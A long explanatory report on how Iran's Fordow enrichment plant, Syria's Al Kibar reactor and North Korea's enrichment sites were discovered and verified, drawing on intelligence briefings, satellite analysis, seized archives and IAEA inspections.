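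On Friday 25 September, Obama, Nicolas Sarkozy of France and Gordon Brown of Britain announced the plant at a summit in Pittsburgh, without giving its exact location. Diplomats told reporters that it was at a former missile site on a mountain north-east of Qom, and private analysts began searching satellite pictures. Within days, the defence consultancy IHS Jane's had picked out a site that Barzashka and Oelrich considered the best match. The tunnel entrances had been there for at least five years, but outside experts found them less than a week after learning roughly where to look and what to look for.

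American officials said that Iran had written to the IAEA because it knew it had been caught. At the Friday briefing, one of them said the United States had "learned" that Iran knew the site was no longer secret. Later in the briefing, this was weakened to "we believe". He insisted that the Americans had known this before Monday, but he and his colleagues would not say how they knew or how Iran had found out.

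Porter noticed the change of verb. In an October 2009 article for Common Dreams, he quoted answers that the government had prepared and issued on the day of the briefing. The answer to why Iran had decided to reveal the plant then was "We do not know," and it was in the part of the document that the intelligence agencies drafted. The talking points were also cautious, stating that fear of exposure "may have" prompted the letter.

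Porter suggested that Iran had always meant to announce the plant and chose a moment that suited it, shortly before the talks and before construction made the plant's purpose obvious. President Ahmadinejad also claimed to have planned the disclosure all along. The IAEA's November 2009 report gives this some support. On 22 September, a day after the Fordow letter, Iran sent the agency design information for a planned power reactor at Darkhovin, which inspectors had been requesting since December 2007. Iran said it made both disclosures out of a desire to cooperate. This looks like a government settling outstanding issues before a negotiation, but a government that had just learned of its exposure would also want its disclosure to look routine.

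Porter was right that the officials had presented an inference as a fact, but his own explanation is an inference too. The timing doesn't help much in choosing between them. Iran wrote at about the time the American briefing was due to be ready, but both governments were working towards the same UN meetings and talks. The American explanation seems somewhat more likely, because Iran had kept quiet for years and then sent a letter with almost nothing in it, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

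### What the inspectors found

Iran agreed on 4 October to let inspectors in, and they visited on 26 and 27 October. They found a plant at an advanced stage of construction, with room for 16 cascades and about 3,000 centrifuges. No centrifuges had arrived. Mounting pads, pipes, cables and the traps that catch uranium gas were in place but not yet connected. Iran said it had brought in no nuclear material and planned to start the plant in 2011.

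The visit confirmed the plant's general purpose, which photographs of the mountain could not do. Inspectors saw a row of mounting pads with cascade piping, which an ammunition store would be unlikely to have. The visit also gave outsiders a rare check on secret intelligence. Several governments had given the IAEA extensive details of the plant's design, and the agency found them consistent with what its inspectors saw.

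The Americans had been less accurate about timing. On 25 September the briefing official thought Iran was probably "at least a few months, perhaps more" from having all the centrifuges installed. Fox News went further and described a cluster of 3,000 connected centrifuges. Barzashka and Oelrich pointed out that Iran had taken about a year to install roughly that number at Natanz. Even if Iran now worked twice as fast, a plant within six months of operating should already have had some centrifuges inside, but Fordow had none. The intelligence agencies' written answer, that enrichment could not begin before 2010, was more cautious.

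### When did construction begin?

The inspectors also asked when Iran had started building Fordow. The answers differ partly because some people dated the start of the tunnel, others the start of the plant, and others the decision to put the plant in the tunnel.

| Who | Start of work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Second half of 2007 | Its own letter of 28 October 2009 |
| IAEA | 2002 to 2004, then again from 2006 | Commercial satellite pictures |
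| ISIS | Between 10 June 2006 and mid-June 2007 | Comparison of dated satellite pictures |
| US officials | Before March 2007 | Not disclosed |

Iran told the agency that it had prepared "contingency centers" for various organisations because of threats of military attack. It said that in the second half of 2007 the Atomic Energy Organization received one of these as a back-up for Natanz and began building the enrichment plant.

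ISIS dated the start of the work by finding the last satellite image without new construction and the first image with it. At first, these were almost 18 months apart, from January 2006 and June 2007. In *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, Brannan (2009) used another image to move the earlier limit to 10 June 2006. The mid-June 2007 image shows building materials piled near the tunnel entrances, along with what may be a cement store, so Brannan judged that work must have begun at least several weeks earlier, and possibly months.

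Iran's date was therefore wrong, though perhaps not by much. Barzashka and Oelrich noticed that even the website of Fordo, the village Iran named the plant after, gave 2006 as the start.

The disputed months mattered because Iran announced in March 2007 that it was abandoning the modified reporting code. That month falls within the period in which ISIS places the start of work, so its pictures can't show whether work began before or after the announcement. The IAEA's finding that construction resumed in 2006 supports the American account, if the 2006 work was for the enrichment plant.

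Porter argued in Common Dreams that the 2007 intelligence estimate contradicted the American date. He reasoned that because the estimate had found no sign of covert enrichment up to mid-2007, Iran must have started building at Qom long after it changed its position on the code. That doesn't follow, because the estimate shows what analysts believed in 2007, and they could easily have realised later what the building work had been for.

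The exact month made little legal difference. The IAEA rejected Iran's defence that the older reporting rule applied, and found that even by Iran's own dates, it should have reported in 2007 that it had decided to build the plant, rather than in September 2009. The UN Security Council had also demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend all enrichment-related work, in resolutions that Iran rejected.

Iran had a reason for secrecy unrelated to wanting a bomb, which was fear of an American attack. In early 2007 American newspapers were widely discussing air strikes, and the United States had sent a second aircraft carrier to the Gulf. Hamidreza Taraghi, a politician in Iran's governing coalition, said that April that Iran "should not volunteer information regarding our nuclear sites" because the Americans might misuse it. The fear was reasonable, given that the United States bombed Fordow in 2025.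 It would explain hiding any enrichment plant, civilian or military, so secrecy alone was poor evidence of what Iran meant to make there.

### What the seized archive changed

Early in 2018, Israel seized a collection of Iranian nuclear documents in Tehran. On 30 April, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented some of them, including a plan of an underground site. The next day, Albright and Pabian (2018), in *It Fits! Qom Site Layout*, laid the plan over a satellite view of Fordow and found that the tunnel entrances lined up.

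*The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019), a fuller study, traces the plant to the Amad Plan, Iran's programme in the early 2000s to make five nuclear weapons small enough for missiles. The project's code name was Al Ghadir. The three analysts compared a photograph in the archive, which shows the plant's support buildings under construction, with satellite pictures and dated it to 2004 or earlier. They concluded that construction had begun as early as 2002. According to the documents, the plant would enrich uranium that Iran had already enriched to about 3 percent up to weapons grade, producing enough for at least one or two bombs a year.

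Most of the enrichment work goes into the first few percent, and Albright and colleagues estimated that starting with uranium already at 3 percent would roughly triple a plant's output of weapons-grade uranium. This may be why the *Washington Post*'s sources spoke of two or three bombs a year when the US government's written estimate was about one, although those sources also assumed better centrifuges.

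The archive mainly changed the dating of Iran's plan to enrich uranium at the site. In 2009 Brannan thought the early tunnels were probably a general military site that Iran later converted. If the documents are genuine, the tunnels were meant for enrichment from the start, and Iran's story about a contingency centre was false. The Amad Plan wound down after 2003 and the military later handed the site to the Atomic Energy Organization, possibly in 2007, so that part of Iran's story could still be true.

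As far as Albright and colleagues could tell, neither Western intelligence nor the IAEA knew of Al Ghadir before 2018. This makes the discovery of Fordow look less impressive. If the officials who gave the 2004 date were right, their services were already studying the mountain soon after Iran had started a plant there to make uranium for bombs, but did not recognise what it was. The NCRI was vague, but it had at least said in 2005 that tunnels near Qom were part of the nuclear programme.

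The archive contains nothing about what happened to the plant after 2003, so it can't show what Iran intended in 2009. To assess Iran's intentions, Albright and colleagues relied on what inspectors had seen in October 2009. One of the two halls had piping suited to producing low-enriched uranium, as Iran had declared. In the other, workers were tearing out the cascade piping and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the centrifuges. Iran said it was doing this work because it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens for heating the uranium containers.

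Some inspectors didn't believe this and suspected that Iran was hurriedly converting a hall designed to make weapons-grade uranium into a civilian one. Highly enriched uranium has to be kept in small containers to avoid an accidental chain reaction, so a hall for making it needs a smaller feed area than one that starts with natural uranium.

The IAEA mentioned none of this in its November 2009 report, which recorded that the plant matched the design information Iran had supplied. But Iran had submitted that information on 18 October, more than three weeks after the announcement in Pittsburgh, and could have revised the design by then. When the inspectors returned two weeks after their first visit, all the piping in the second hall was gone. Albright and colleagues found the inspectors' suspicion convincing, but conceded that not everyone accepts it and that some evidence counts against it.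 Iran denies ever designing the plant to make anything but low-enriched uranium.

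## Why was Syria's reactor at Al Kibar found only shortly before it was finished?

American analysts found the building at Al Kibar in satellite pictures in about 2005 or 2006, but they could not tell that it was a reactor. Israel learned what it was in March 2007, when its agents copied photographs of the inside from a Syrian official's computer. Syria had been building it since about 2001, and by August 2007 American analysts thought the reactor could start operating at any time.

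### A plain box near the river

The reactor stood in a desert canyon in eastern Syria, about 800 metres from the Euphrates. It was a graphite reactor cooled by carbon dioxide gas and would have run on natural uranium, so Syria did not need an enrichment plant. North Korea has a similar reactor at Yongbyon, which made the plutonium for its weapons. According to NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, the Yongbyon reactor can produce 25 megawatts of heat, and the Syrian one could have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year.

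Much of the public information about how Syria hid the reactor comes from the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), a transcript of unnamed officials talking reporters through photographs and a video. The officials said the reactor hall originally had much the same outline as the one at Yongbyon. The Syrians then put thin outer walls and a light roof around it, leaving a large, featureless block. Israeli intelligence nicknamed it "the Cube", according to Oleson's *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (2019), an article in a journal for former American intelligence officers.

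Analysts hunting for a reactor look mainly for its cooling system, but also for heavy electrical equipment and large ventilation systems. The officials said none of these was visible from outside the building. Pipes ran from the Euphrates up the canyon to an underground tank. Pumps would push water from the tank through heat exchangers inside the building, and a separate pipeline would return it to the river. The pump house on the riverbank was visible, but it could have been for irrigation. The Syrians also finished the pipeline and pump house only in early August 2007, so the cooling system, the most useful clue, was incomplete until a month before Israel bombed the site.

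The canyon hid the building from nearby roads, and an earth mound blocked the view from the canyon floor. The site had no obvious guards and no anti-aircraft missiles nearby. Oleson, drawing on a book by the journalist Yaakov Katz, adds that rubble lay about and animals wandered through. At Fordow, a missile battery had drawn the CIA's attention to the mountain. Syria avoided attracting attention that way, but left its reactor undefended. President Bashar al-Assad later cited the lack of defences as evidence of innocence. He told the BBC that the site had no "protection, any air defence", according to al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026).

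The Americans were also unlucky with their pictures. When they looked back through the archive, the only good images showed a building already complete on the outside. An image from before the false roof went on might have shown an outline that a specialist on North Korea would recognise. By contrast, a commercial satellite happened to pass over Natanz while the underground halls were still open. Nobody seems to have had a reason to look closely at the desert around Al Kibar until the building was enclosed.

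### Clues that pointed to Syria but not to a reactor

The Americans already suspected that Syria was doing something nuclear. In 2001 they learned that people from North Korea's nuclear programme were dealing with senior Syrian officials, and they traced these contacts to about 1997 by going back over older material. Another lead was that in 2002 North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria and looking for a part for a gas-cooled reactor. By 2003 American analysts judged that the dealings were probably nuclear because of who was involved, but they did not know what the two countries were building or where.

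In 2005 analysts received indications of a joint project somewhere in the Deir ez-Zor region. They searched satellite images of the area and found a large unidentified building near the river. The procurement leads and the contacts had alerted them, and the regional tip let them find the site. They then could not identify the building for a year or more, because more pictures of its exterior could not show what it contained.

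This may make the early evidence sound clearer than it was. One of the officials said that information acquired later "illuminates the past", meaning that analysts had collected some of the clues without understanding them. Crail pointed out in *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* that the CIA never named North Korea as a possible nuclear supplier to Syria in its unclassified reports to Congress between 2001 and 2006. In a 2004 report, it expressed concern about A. Q. Khan's network instead. The CIA may have been protecting its sources, but the omission would also make sense if the North Korean connection still looked weak.

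Oleson repeats a report from the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that the US National Security Agency noticed heavy telephone traffic between Pyongyang and Al Kibar in the spring of 2004 and told Israel. If so, the agency knew the site's location a year before the officials said they knew even the region. The calls may have been real, and someone may have added the site's name to the story later. The officials' version is more believable, since they had no reason to make their own service look slower.

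### How Israel got inside

Israel began looking harder after its intelligence chiefs were surprised to learn, in December 2003, that Libya had a nuclear programme, which the Americans and British had uncovered. Two months later, according to Oleson, analysts at the Mossad reported that Syria had one too. The Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, was sceptical. In mid-2006 Israeli military intelligence told the Mossad that it also suspected a Syrian programme, and asked for help settling the question because it did not run covert operations itself.

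Oleson also relays a claim that an Iranian general, Ali Reza Askari, defected around the start of 2007 and told the Americans that North Korea was helping Syria build a weapons programme with Iranian money. At least the part about money is doubtful, because when reporters asked in April 2008 about a nuclear connection between Iran and North Korea, the American officials said they knew of none.

The Mossad targeted Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. In the first days of March 2007, he was in Vienna for a meeting of the IAEA's Board of Governors. While he was out, Mossad agents entered the place where he was staying, copied material from his computer and left within an hour. The material included roughly three dozen colour photographs taken inside the building at Al Kibar. The most detailed account is Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012), which draws on interviews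 with about two dozen Israeli and American officials.

Accounts of the operation differ on several points:

- *Der Spiegel* placed it in London. Vienna seems likelier, because the Board meeting gave Othman a reason to be there, but Israel has not published its own record.
- Makovsky calls the place Othman's home, although he also describes him as being in town for the meeting.
- Oleson adds that the agents left behind a program that let them go on watching the computer. Makovsky doesn't mention one.

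A more important difference is that Makovsky writes that North Korean workers appeared in the photographs. But at the time of the strike, American officials had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this particular reactor, which would be odd if they had clear pictures of them doing it. Asked in 2008 for photographs of North Koreans at the site, one official first said no, then said there was nothing more compelling than what he had already shown. His best picture was of Othman standing beside Chon Chibu, who ran the plant at Yongbyon that makes reactor fuel. Syrian number plates showed that it was taken in Syria, but it had no date and did not include the reactor.

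### Checking the photographs

Dagan took the photographs to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert on 8 March. On 18 April Israel's defence minister told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, about the reactor. Dagan then flew to Washington and briefed Vice-President Dick Cheney, CIA director Michael Hayden and national security adviser Stephen Hadley.

The Americans could not accept the pictures without checking them. Four years earlier they had invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, and these pictures came from a country that wanted them to act. The pictures could have been forged, or could have shown some other reactor. President Bush told his intelligence chiefs, "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure," according to a former official quoted by Makovsky.

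CIA analysts first checked whether the photographs showed the building at Al Kibar. They compared the windows, doors and holes in the walls with those in satellite images, and everything matched. To place the interior photographs, they worked outwards from the reactor. One picture showed part of the reactor and a crawlspace behind it. Using other pictures, they traced a path from the crawlspace to a wall, then to a window with a ventilation duct coming through it. The satellite images showed a duct coming out of a window in the same place, so the reactor in the photographs was inside that building.

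The photographs covered several stages of construction, including the time before the false roof was added, when the building's outline still resembled Yongbyon's. They also showed equipment inside that would be hard to explain in an ordinary military building. The top of the reactor vessel had vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, arranged similarly to those in the North Korean reactor. The vessel's steel liner was covered in small water pipes to protect the surrounding concrete from heat and radiation.

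The analysts also considered other uses. The site lacked the power lines and switching equipment that a power station would need, and the turbines and fuel tanks that an oil-fired one would need. It had no pipes leading away for irrigation or water treatment. Syria already had better facilities for research. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures for the US government, and experts at the Department of Energy accepted the photographs as genuine. Finally, the CIA set up a separate team to challenge the finding. The team concluded that if it wasn't a nuclear reactor, "then it's a fake nuclear reactor".

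The satellite images were necessary to identify the reactor, but they weren't enough. The Americans had been looking at the building for at least a year without knowing what it was. The photographs from Othman's computer showed them the inside of a building, and the satellite images then showed that it was the same one. If Othman had kept no photographs on his computer, the reactor might well have started up unidentified. Once it was running, its heat would have been much harder to hide, but bombing it could have spread radioactive material into the Euphrates.

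### Sure of the reactor, unsure of the bomb

American intelligence gave Bush four judgements, each with its own level of confidence:

| Judgement | Confidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| North Korea and Syria had a long nuclear relationship | High |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, and higher afterwards |
| Its plutonium was meant for weapons | Low |

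The last judgement was that the reactor was for weapons. The officials believed this because they could think of no other use for it, and Hayden told Bush so. But they rated the judgement as low confidence because they had found no reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium and no sign of work on a warhead. One of them explained to reporters in 2008 that the label described the amount of evidence behind a belief, rather than how firmly the analysts held it. Other people, including a president, could easily miss that distinction.

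Bush wrote in his memoir that he told Olmert he couldn't justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons program. He proposed sending Assad an ultimatum to dismantle the reactor under international supervision. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) attributes this caution to the Iraq war and says the intelligence community was unwilling to support another big military operation based mainly on its own data. Olmert rejected diplomacy because he thought Syria would stall until the reactor was running.

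In June, Israel sent commandos to within a mile of the site for more photographs and soil samples. Oleson cites a report that the Syrians noticed the commandos, who returned without convincing evidence. Makovsky does not mention that the Syrians noticed them.

Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the building with seventeen tonnes of explosives shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007, killing at least ten workers. According to the U.S. government, Syria had not yet loaded the reactor with fuel.

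### Seven months of silence

Neither Syria nor Israel wanted to say that a reactor had been bombed. Syria announced that its air defences had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped some munitions in the desert. Israel kept quiet because its psychologists had advised that Assad would be less likely to retaliate if he could keep denying that he had lost a reactor. The United States kept quiet for the same reason, and because some officials wanted to protect nuclear talks with North Korea.

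The public therefore learned about the reactor mostly from leaks. In October ISIS, the research group that had helped to identify Natanz, published satellite photographs of the site and cautiously supported the theory that it was a reactor. The IAEA also examined satellite images that month but reached no conclusion. It said it had no information about a secret Syrian facility and asked any government that did to share it. Its analysts faced the same problem as the Americans the year before, even though the bombing had since made clear which building to examine.

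Meanwhile Syria was clearing the ruins, often at night or under tarpaulins. On 10 October it blew up what was left. This partly backfired, because the blast removed the light outer structure but left the heavy reinforced concrete standing. American analysts could now see the remains of the reactor vessel and the shielded rooms for the heat exchangers, in the positions their computer model had predicted. By the end of the month the Syrians had covered everything with earth, and they then put up a new metal building on top.

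American officials presented their evidence to Congress and the press on 24 April 2008. They said the risk of a war had receded and they wanted to press North Korea into fully disclosing its nuclear dealings. They would not say how they got the photographs, only that they had "acquired" them.

### What the sceptics doubted

Some well-informed people had not believed the leaks, including, according to NTI, the non-proliferation expert Joseph Cirincione and the IAEA's ElBaradei. Jeffrey Lewis, who called the site the "Box on the Euphrates", wrote "Well, finally, some evidence" when he heard that officials would show pictures of a reactor vessel (Arms Control Wonk, *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor*, 2008).

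The sceptics had good reason to wait for stronger evidence. Until April 2008 the public evidence consisted of a square building near a river and the word of anonymous officials, and Syria was quick to bring up what such officials had said about Iraq. The photographs released that month made it hard to doubt that the building held a reactor, though they left other questions open.

Reporters at the briefing raised the main doubts. The reactor would have needed many tonnes of uranium fuel, and the officials had no information to share about its source. There was no reprocessing plant near the site. One reporter noted that the basic design came from Calder Hall, an old British power station, and had been available for decades, so Syria might have copied it without North Korean help. The officials responded by citing their decade of evidence about contacts between Syria and North Korea. Crail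 thought the missing fuel also made it unclear how close the reactor had been to operating, since testing with fuel inside would have taken further weeks or months.

ElBaradei complained instead that the United States should have given its information to the IAEA, whose job was to check such claims, and that Israel's bombing had undermined verification. He promised to investigate. The stricter reporting rule that the IAEA's Board adopted in 1992 clearly required Syria to report the reactor before building it.

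He was right that secrecy made the inspectors' work much harder. Syria would probably have refused or delayed an inspection in the summer of 2007, as it did later, but it would have had to explain a standing reactor. Instead, inspectors found a hillside bulldozed over the remains. Israel objected that delay was dangerous because the reactor might have started while diplomats argued. Both points seem sound. The IAEA took eighteen years to settle most of the facts.

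### What the inspectors found

Syria let IAEA inspectors into Al Kibar for one day, 23 June 2008. In November the agency reported that their samples contained a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria suggested that the uranium came from Israeli munitions. Uranium munitions normally use depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. In February 2009 the IAEA called Syria's explanation unlikely. The inspectors later reported finding graphite too.

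Syria denied the IAEA further visits to the site and access to three other places that seemed connected with it. It argued that safeguards did not apply because the building had been an ordinary military one. The IAEA replied that its agreement with Syria makes no exception for military sites. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor". It based this on the building's dimensions, the layout of the site and its water pumps, the uranium particles, and the problems with Syria's account. The following month its Board found Syria in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

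The investigation then made little progress until 2024, when Assad's government, in its last year, let inspectors take samples at the three related sites. At one site, the inspectors found many particles of natural uranium that had been processed by people. Some matched the kind produced when concentrated ore is turned into uranium oxide, according to Arms Control Today (2025). This was the first physical sign from outside Al Kibar that Syria had been processing uranium for the project.

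The best evidence came after Assad fell in December 2024. On 17 July 2026 the new government wrote to the IAEA about a store of nuclear material it had found, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, visited in August. His team had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of finished fuel rods (Murphy, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, 2026). At another site they saw large quantities of graphite (Axios, *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time*, 2026).

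Intelligence services already knew something about the store. Israel and the United States had been watching a place called Site 99 for about two years, and Israeli officials told Axios that it held material from the reactor project. But a week before Grossi's visit, American officials were describing the newly found material as yellowcake, the powder that mills make from uranium ore (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Most of it was reactor fuel, a much more advanced product, but that became clear only when inspectors went inside.

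Officials could not explain the fuel in 2008, but the IAEA reported on 1 September 2026 that Syria had made the rods itself, at a plant it never declared. Excavations at Al Kibar had also uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) records that the agency confirmed a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor similar to the one at Yongbyon. *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Grossi described it as "almost completed". On 9 September the Board unanimously adopted a decision that Syria welcomed, according to the Syrian state news agency's *Syria welcomes decision adopted by IAEA Board of Governors* (Eyon, 2026).

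The purpose of the plutonium can still only be inferred. Grossi said that the reactor suited weapons production very well, but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". His agency listed the reactor, the fuel plant and the fuel store as undeclared facilities, but no reprocessing plant. American intelligence had only low confidence in 2007 that the plutonium was for weapons, because a reprocessing plant was missing then too.

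## How did North Korea's enrichment plants come to light?

Foreign governments learned from North Korea's purchases abroad that it was trying to enrich uranium, and in 2002 the United States accused it of running a secret programme. But the purchases didn't lead anyone to a plant. Outsiders first saw one in November 2010, when North Korea showed three American visitors its plant at Yongbyon. Researchers publicly located a second site, at Kangson on the edge of Pyongyang, in 2018. Experts then disagreed for years about whether it enriched uranium.

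### Two dozen centrifuges from Pakistan

In the 1990s other governments worried mostly about North Korea's plutonium. Under the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor at Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal also held it to an earlier promise to South Korea not to enrich uranium. Olli Heinonen, who used to run the IAEA's safeguards department, writes in *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (2020) that this promise got little attention, partly because people thought North Korea couldn't enrich uranium.

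He thinks North Korea had started work on enrichment by the late 1980s, when it bought vacuum equipment from European companies that were also involved in enrichment efforts in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Pakistan. It got more help from A. Q. Khan, whose network also supplied Iran. *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* (Lewis and Lair, 2025) describes Khan trading centrifuges for North Korean Nodong missiles.

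Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote in his 2006 memoir that Khan had sent nearly two dozen centrifuges, a flow meter, special oils and "coaching on centrifuge technology", including visits to top-secret plants. Nikitin (2007) quotes the passage in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* but notes that the United States had been unable to confirm this directly with Khan. Accounts of the delivery date range from the late 1990s to 2002. The shipment included P-1 and P-2 centrifuges. The P-2 enriches uranium more than twice as fast as the P-1, and North Korea's later centrifuges resemble it.

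Two dozen centrifuges are far too few to make a bomb, but engineers can take them apart and copy them. Heinonen's rule of thumb is that experienced developers spend the first year testing single machines, the second testing small cascades and the third testing full-size ones, then need two more years to build a plant of 1,000 to 2,000 centrifuges. He estimated that North Korea could have had a plant that size by 2005 at the earliest.

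### Orders for aluminium tubes

North Korea needed materials from abroad to build thousands of copies of the machines. In the early 2000s it tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes from Germany and Russia that were suitable for the outer casing of a P-2 centrifuge. According to press reports cited by Nikitin, it bought 150 tons from Russia. The Belfer Center's *Assessing North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* also lists a 22-ton shipment that was blocked in April 2003 and attempts to buy frequency converters from Japan in 1999 and 2003.

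American suspicion that North Korea was enriching uranium grew slowly until mid-2002, then quickly. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, said that the first information about enrichment-related purchases, from the end of the 1990s, was "sketchy" about whether North Korea was actively pursuing enrichment. An intelligence estimate in June 2002 contained only a few comments about a possible research project. The next month, the United States learned that North Korea had dramatically increased its purchases of centrifuge parts, and by September analysts had concluded that it was working on a production plant. The Arms Control Association's *Doubts Rise on North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Program* (2007) reconstructs this sequence from officials' statements.

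In October the American negotiator James Kelly put the accusation to North Korean officials. The Americans said the North Koreans had admitted it. North Korea denied this, and its foreign minister said its officials had told Kelly only that the country was "entitled" to such a programme. A former senior American official later said that the transcript was less clear-cut than later accounts of the meeting suggested.

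The Agreed Framework soon collapsed. The United States persuaded its partners to suspend fuel oil deliveries, and North Korea threw out the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its reactor. Meanwhile, in November 2002, the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a centrifuge plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

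The CIA gave no location. Five years later, according to Nikitin, US intelligence officials still said they didn't know where the programme was based.

### Why the purchases had no address

Purchase records usually don't show where goods go after they reach port. For example, an engineer at a European manufacturer told Heinonen that the company had shipped several containers for uranium gas to North Korea in the early 2000s, aboard a North Korean ship. The shipment was a good clue that someone planned to enrich uranium, but nobody outside the country could trace the containers from the dock to a building. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 to monitor another shutdown, but their mandate did not cover enrichment.

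Purchases are also a poor guide to how far a programme has got, because they show parts rather than working machines. A former State Department official told the Arms Control Association that North Korea had probably imported enough components for 3,000 to 5,000 centrifuges, and possibly for 6,000 to 7,000. Heinonen cites a later analysis that found purchases from around 2002 and 2003 could have supplied 8,000 to 12,000. But a country with most of the parts could still have no plant if it couldn't buy or make one that was missing.

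In February 2007 Joseph DeTrani, who coordinated American intelligence on North Korea, publicly told a Senate committee that the agencies had been highly confident about the purchases in 2002, but believed only "at the mid-confidence level" that the programme still existed.

Four days earlier, Albright (2007), in *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant*, had argued that a large plant "likely does not exist". The tubes were easy to buy internationally, he wrote, and without evidence about more sensitive parts, they were not enough to establish that North Korea was building a plant, let alone when it would be ready. He added that the CIA had made this assessment while it was misreading a different set of aluminium tubes as proof of an Iraqi centrifuge programme. North Korea's tubes, unlike Iraq's, matched a known centrifuge part, but North Korea might have stored them, or started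 a plant and abandoned it.

North Korea might also have bought the tubes for another country, as a European intelligence agency that knew about the purchase believed at the time. One of the agency's officials became less sure after learning about Khan's sales, but still thought in late 2004 that there was little chance of a large North Korean programme surprising everyone one day.

Albright's criticism of the evidence was fair. But the drop in American confidence may not have been good evidence that the programme had stopped. Nikitin suggested that analysts had become less sure because North Korea was buying less abroad. A State Department official told the Arms Control Association that the purchases had largely stopped, but that North Korea might have learned to make the parts itself. Purchases fall when a country abandons a programme, but also when it no longer needs foreign suppliers.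 VOA suggested in March 2007 that the Americans might also have lost sources when they and Pakistan broke up Khan's network.

North Korea offered its own explanation for the tubes and let American specialists examine them at a missile factory. Foreign Ministry officials told the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker during his 2008 visit that this access showed there was no enrichment programme, according to his trip report, posted by the Nautilus Institute (2011). A few months earlier, an American official had told the *Washington Post* that some of North Korea's explanations made sense and others were "a bit of a stretch".

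### What Hecker saw at Yongbyon

Hecker had directed Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and North Korea had invited him several times to confirm things it wanted outsiders to believe. On each of his six earlier trips, officials had denied that the country was enriching uranium. In 2009 the government changed its position, announcing in April that it would produce its own reactor fuel, in June that it would begin experimental enrichment, and in September that the experiments had succeeded.

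Outsiders expected a modest enrichment program. A month before Hecker's visit, the research group ISIS estimated from North Korea's foreign purchases that the country might have 500 to 1,000 centrifuges, according to Kearney (2010). Hecker expected a couple of dozen.

The visit may have come about because someone at Yongbyon disclosed the plant without approval. *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (Crail, 2010) reports that Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy, heard about the enrichment plant when he visited Yongbyon in early November. Back in Pyongyang, Foreign Ministry officials were surprised that anyone had told him. Pritchard said that nobody would believe the plant was peaceful unless North Korea showed it to international inspectors, or at least to Hecker.

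On 12 November, from an observation area at Yongbyon, Hecker and two Stanford colleagues saw two halls, each about 50 metres long, filled with closely spaced rows of centrifuges. The chief process engineer said that there were 2,000 machines in six cascades, with a capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) called the control room "astonishingly modern". By contrast, the instruments in the complex's reactor and reprocessing plant looked decades old.

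The engineer told Hecker at the start that the hosts hadn't wanted to show the plant but their superiors had told them to. The visitors had to press for each number and spent little time in any room. The hosts insisted that the centrifuges were already making low-enriched uranium for a small power reactor. Hecker couldn't verify this, though nothing he saw contradicted it. He calculated that if North Korea rearranged the cascades, the plant could make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, more than enough for one bomb.

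Hecker had visited the same building in February 2008, when it was a workshop for metal fuel rods, to check that North Korea had disabled it. American monitors watched it until North Korea expelled them in April 2009. The hosts said that work on the enrichment plant began that month and finished a few days before Hecker returned. By their account, North Korea had gutted a building that foreigners knew well and filled it with centrifuges in about nineteen months. Hecker wrote that the plant had gone "undetected in the middle of the Yongbyon fuel fabrication site", though he may not have known everything that intelligence agencies knew.

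Satellite pictures had been more useful for finding the small power reactor. Its builders started work at the end of July 2010, and analysts had spotted the construction site before Hecker saw it in November. The reactor needed a foundation pit about 40 metres by 50, while the centrifuges went into an existing building.

The speed of the work suggested another plant existed. Heinonen's rule of thumb is that developing centrifuges and building a plant of this size takes about five years. Hecker concluded that North Korea must have installed the machines elsewhere before moving them to Yongbyon. He worried most that it had a second plant, of equal or larger size, set up to make bomb material.

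### How researchers found Kangson

In May 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that North Korea had a covert enrichment site "believed to be called Kangsong". It cited work by Albright that was based partly on defectors' testimony. The report gave no location. A team led by Jeffrey Lewis at the Middlebury Institute in California set out to find the site.

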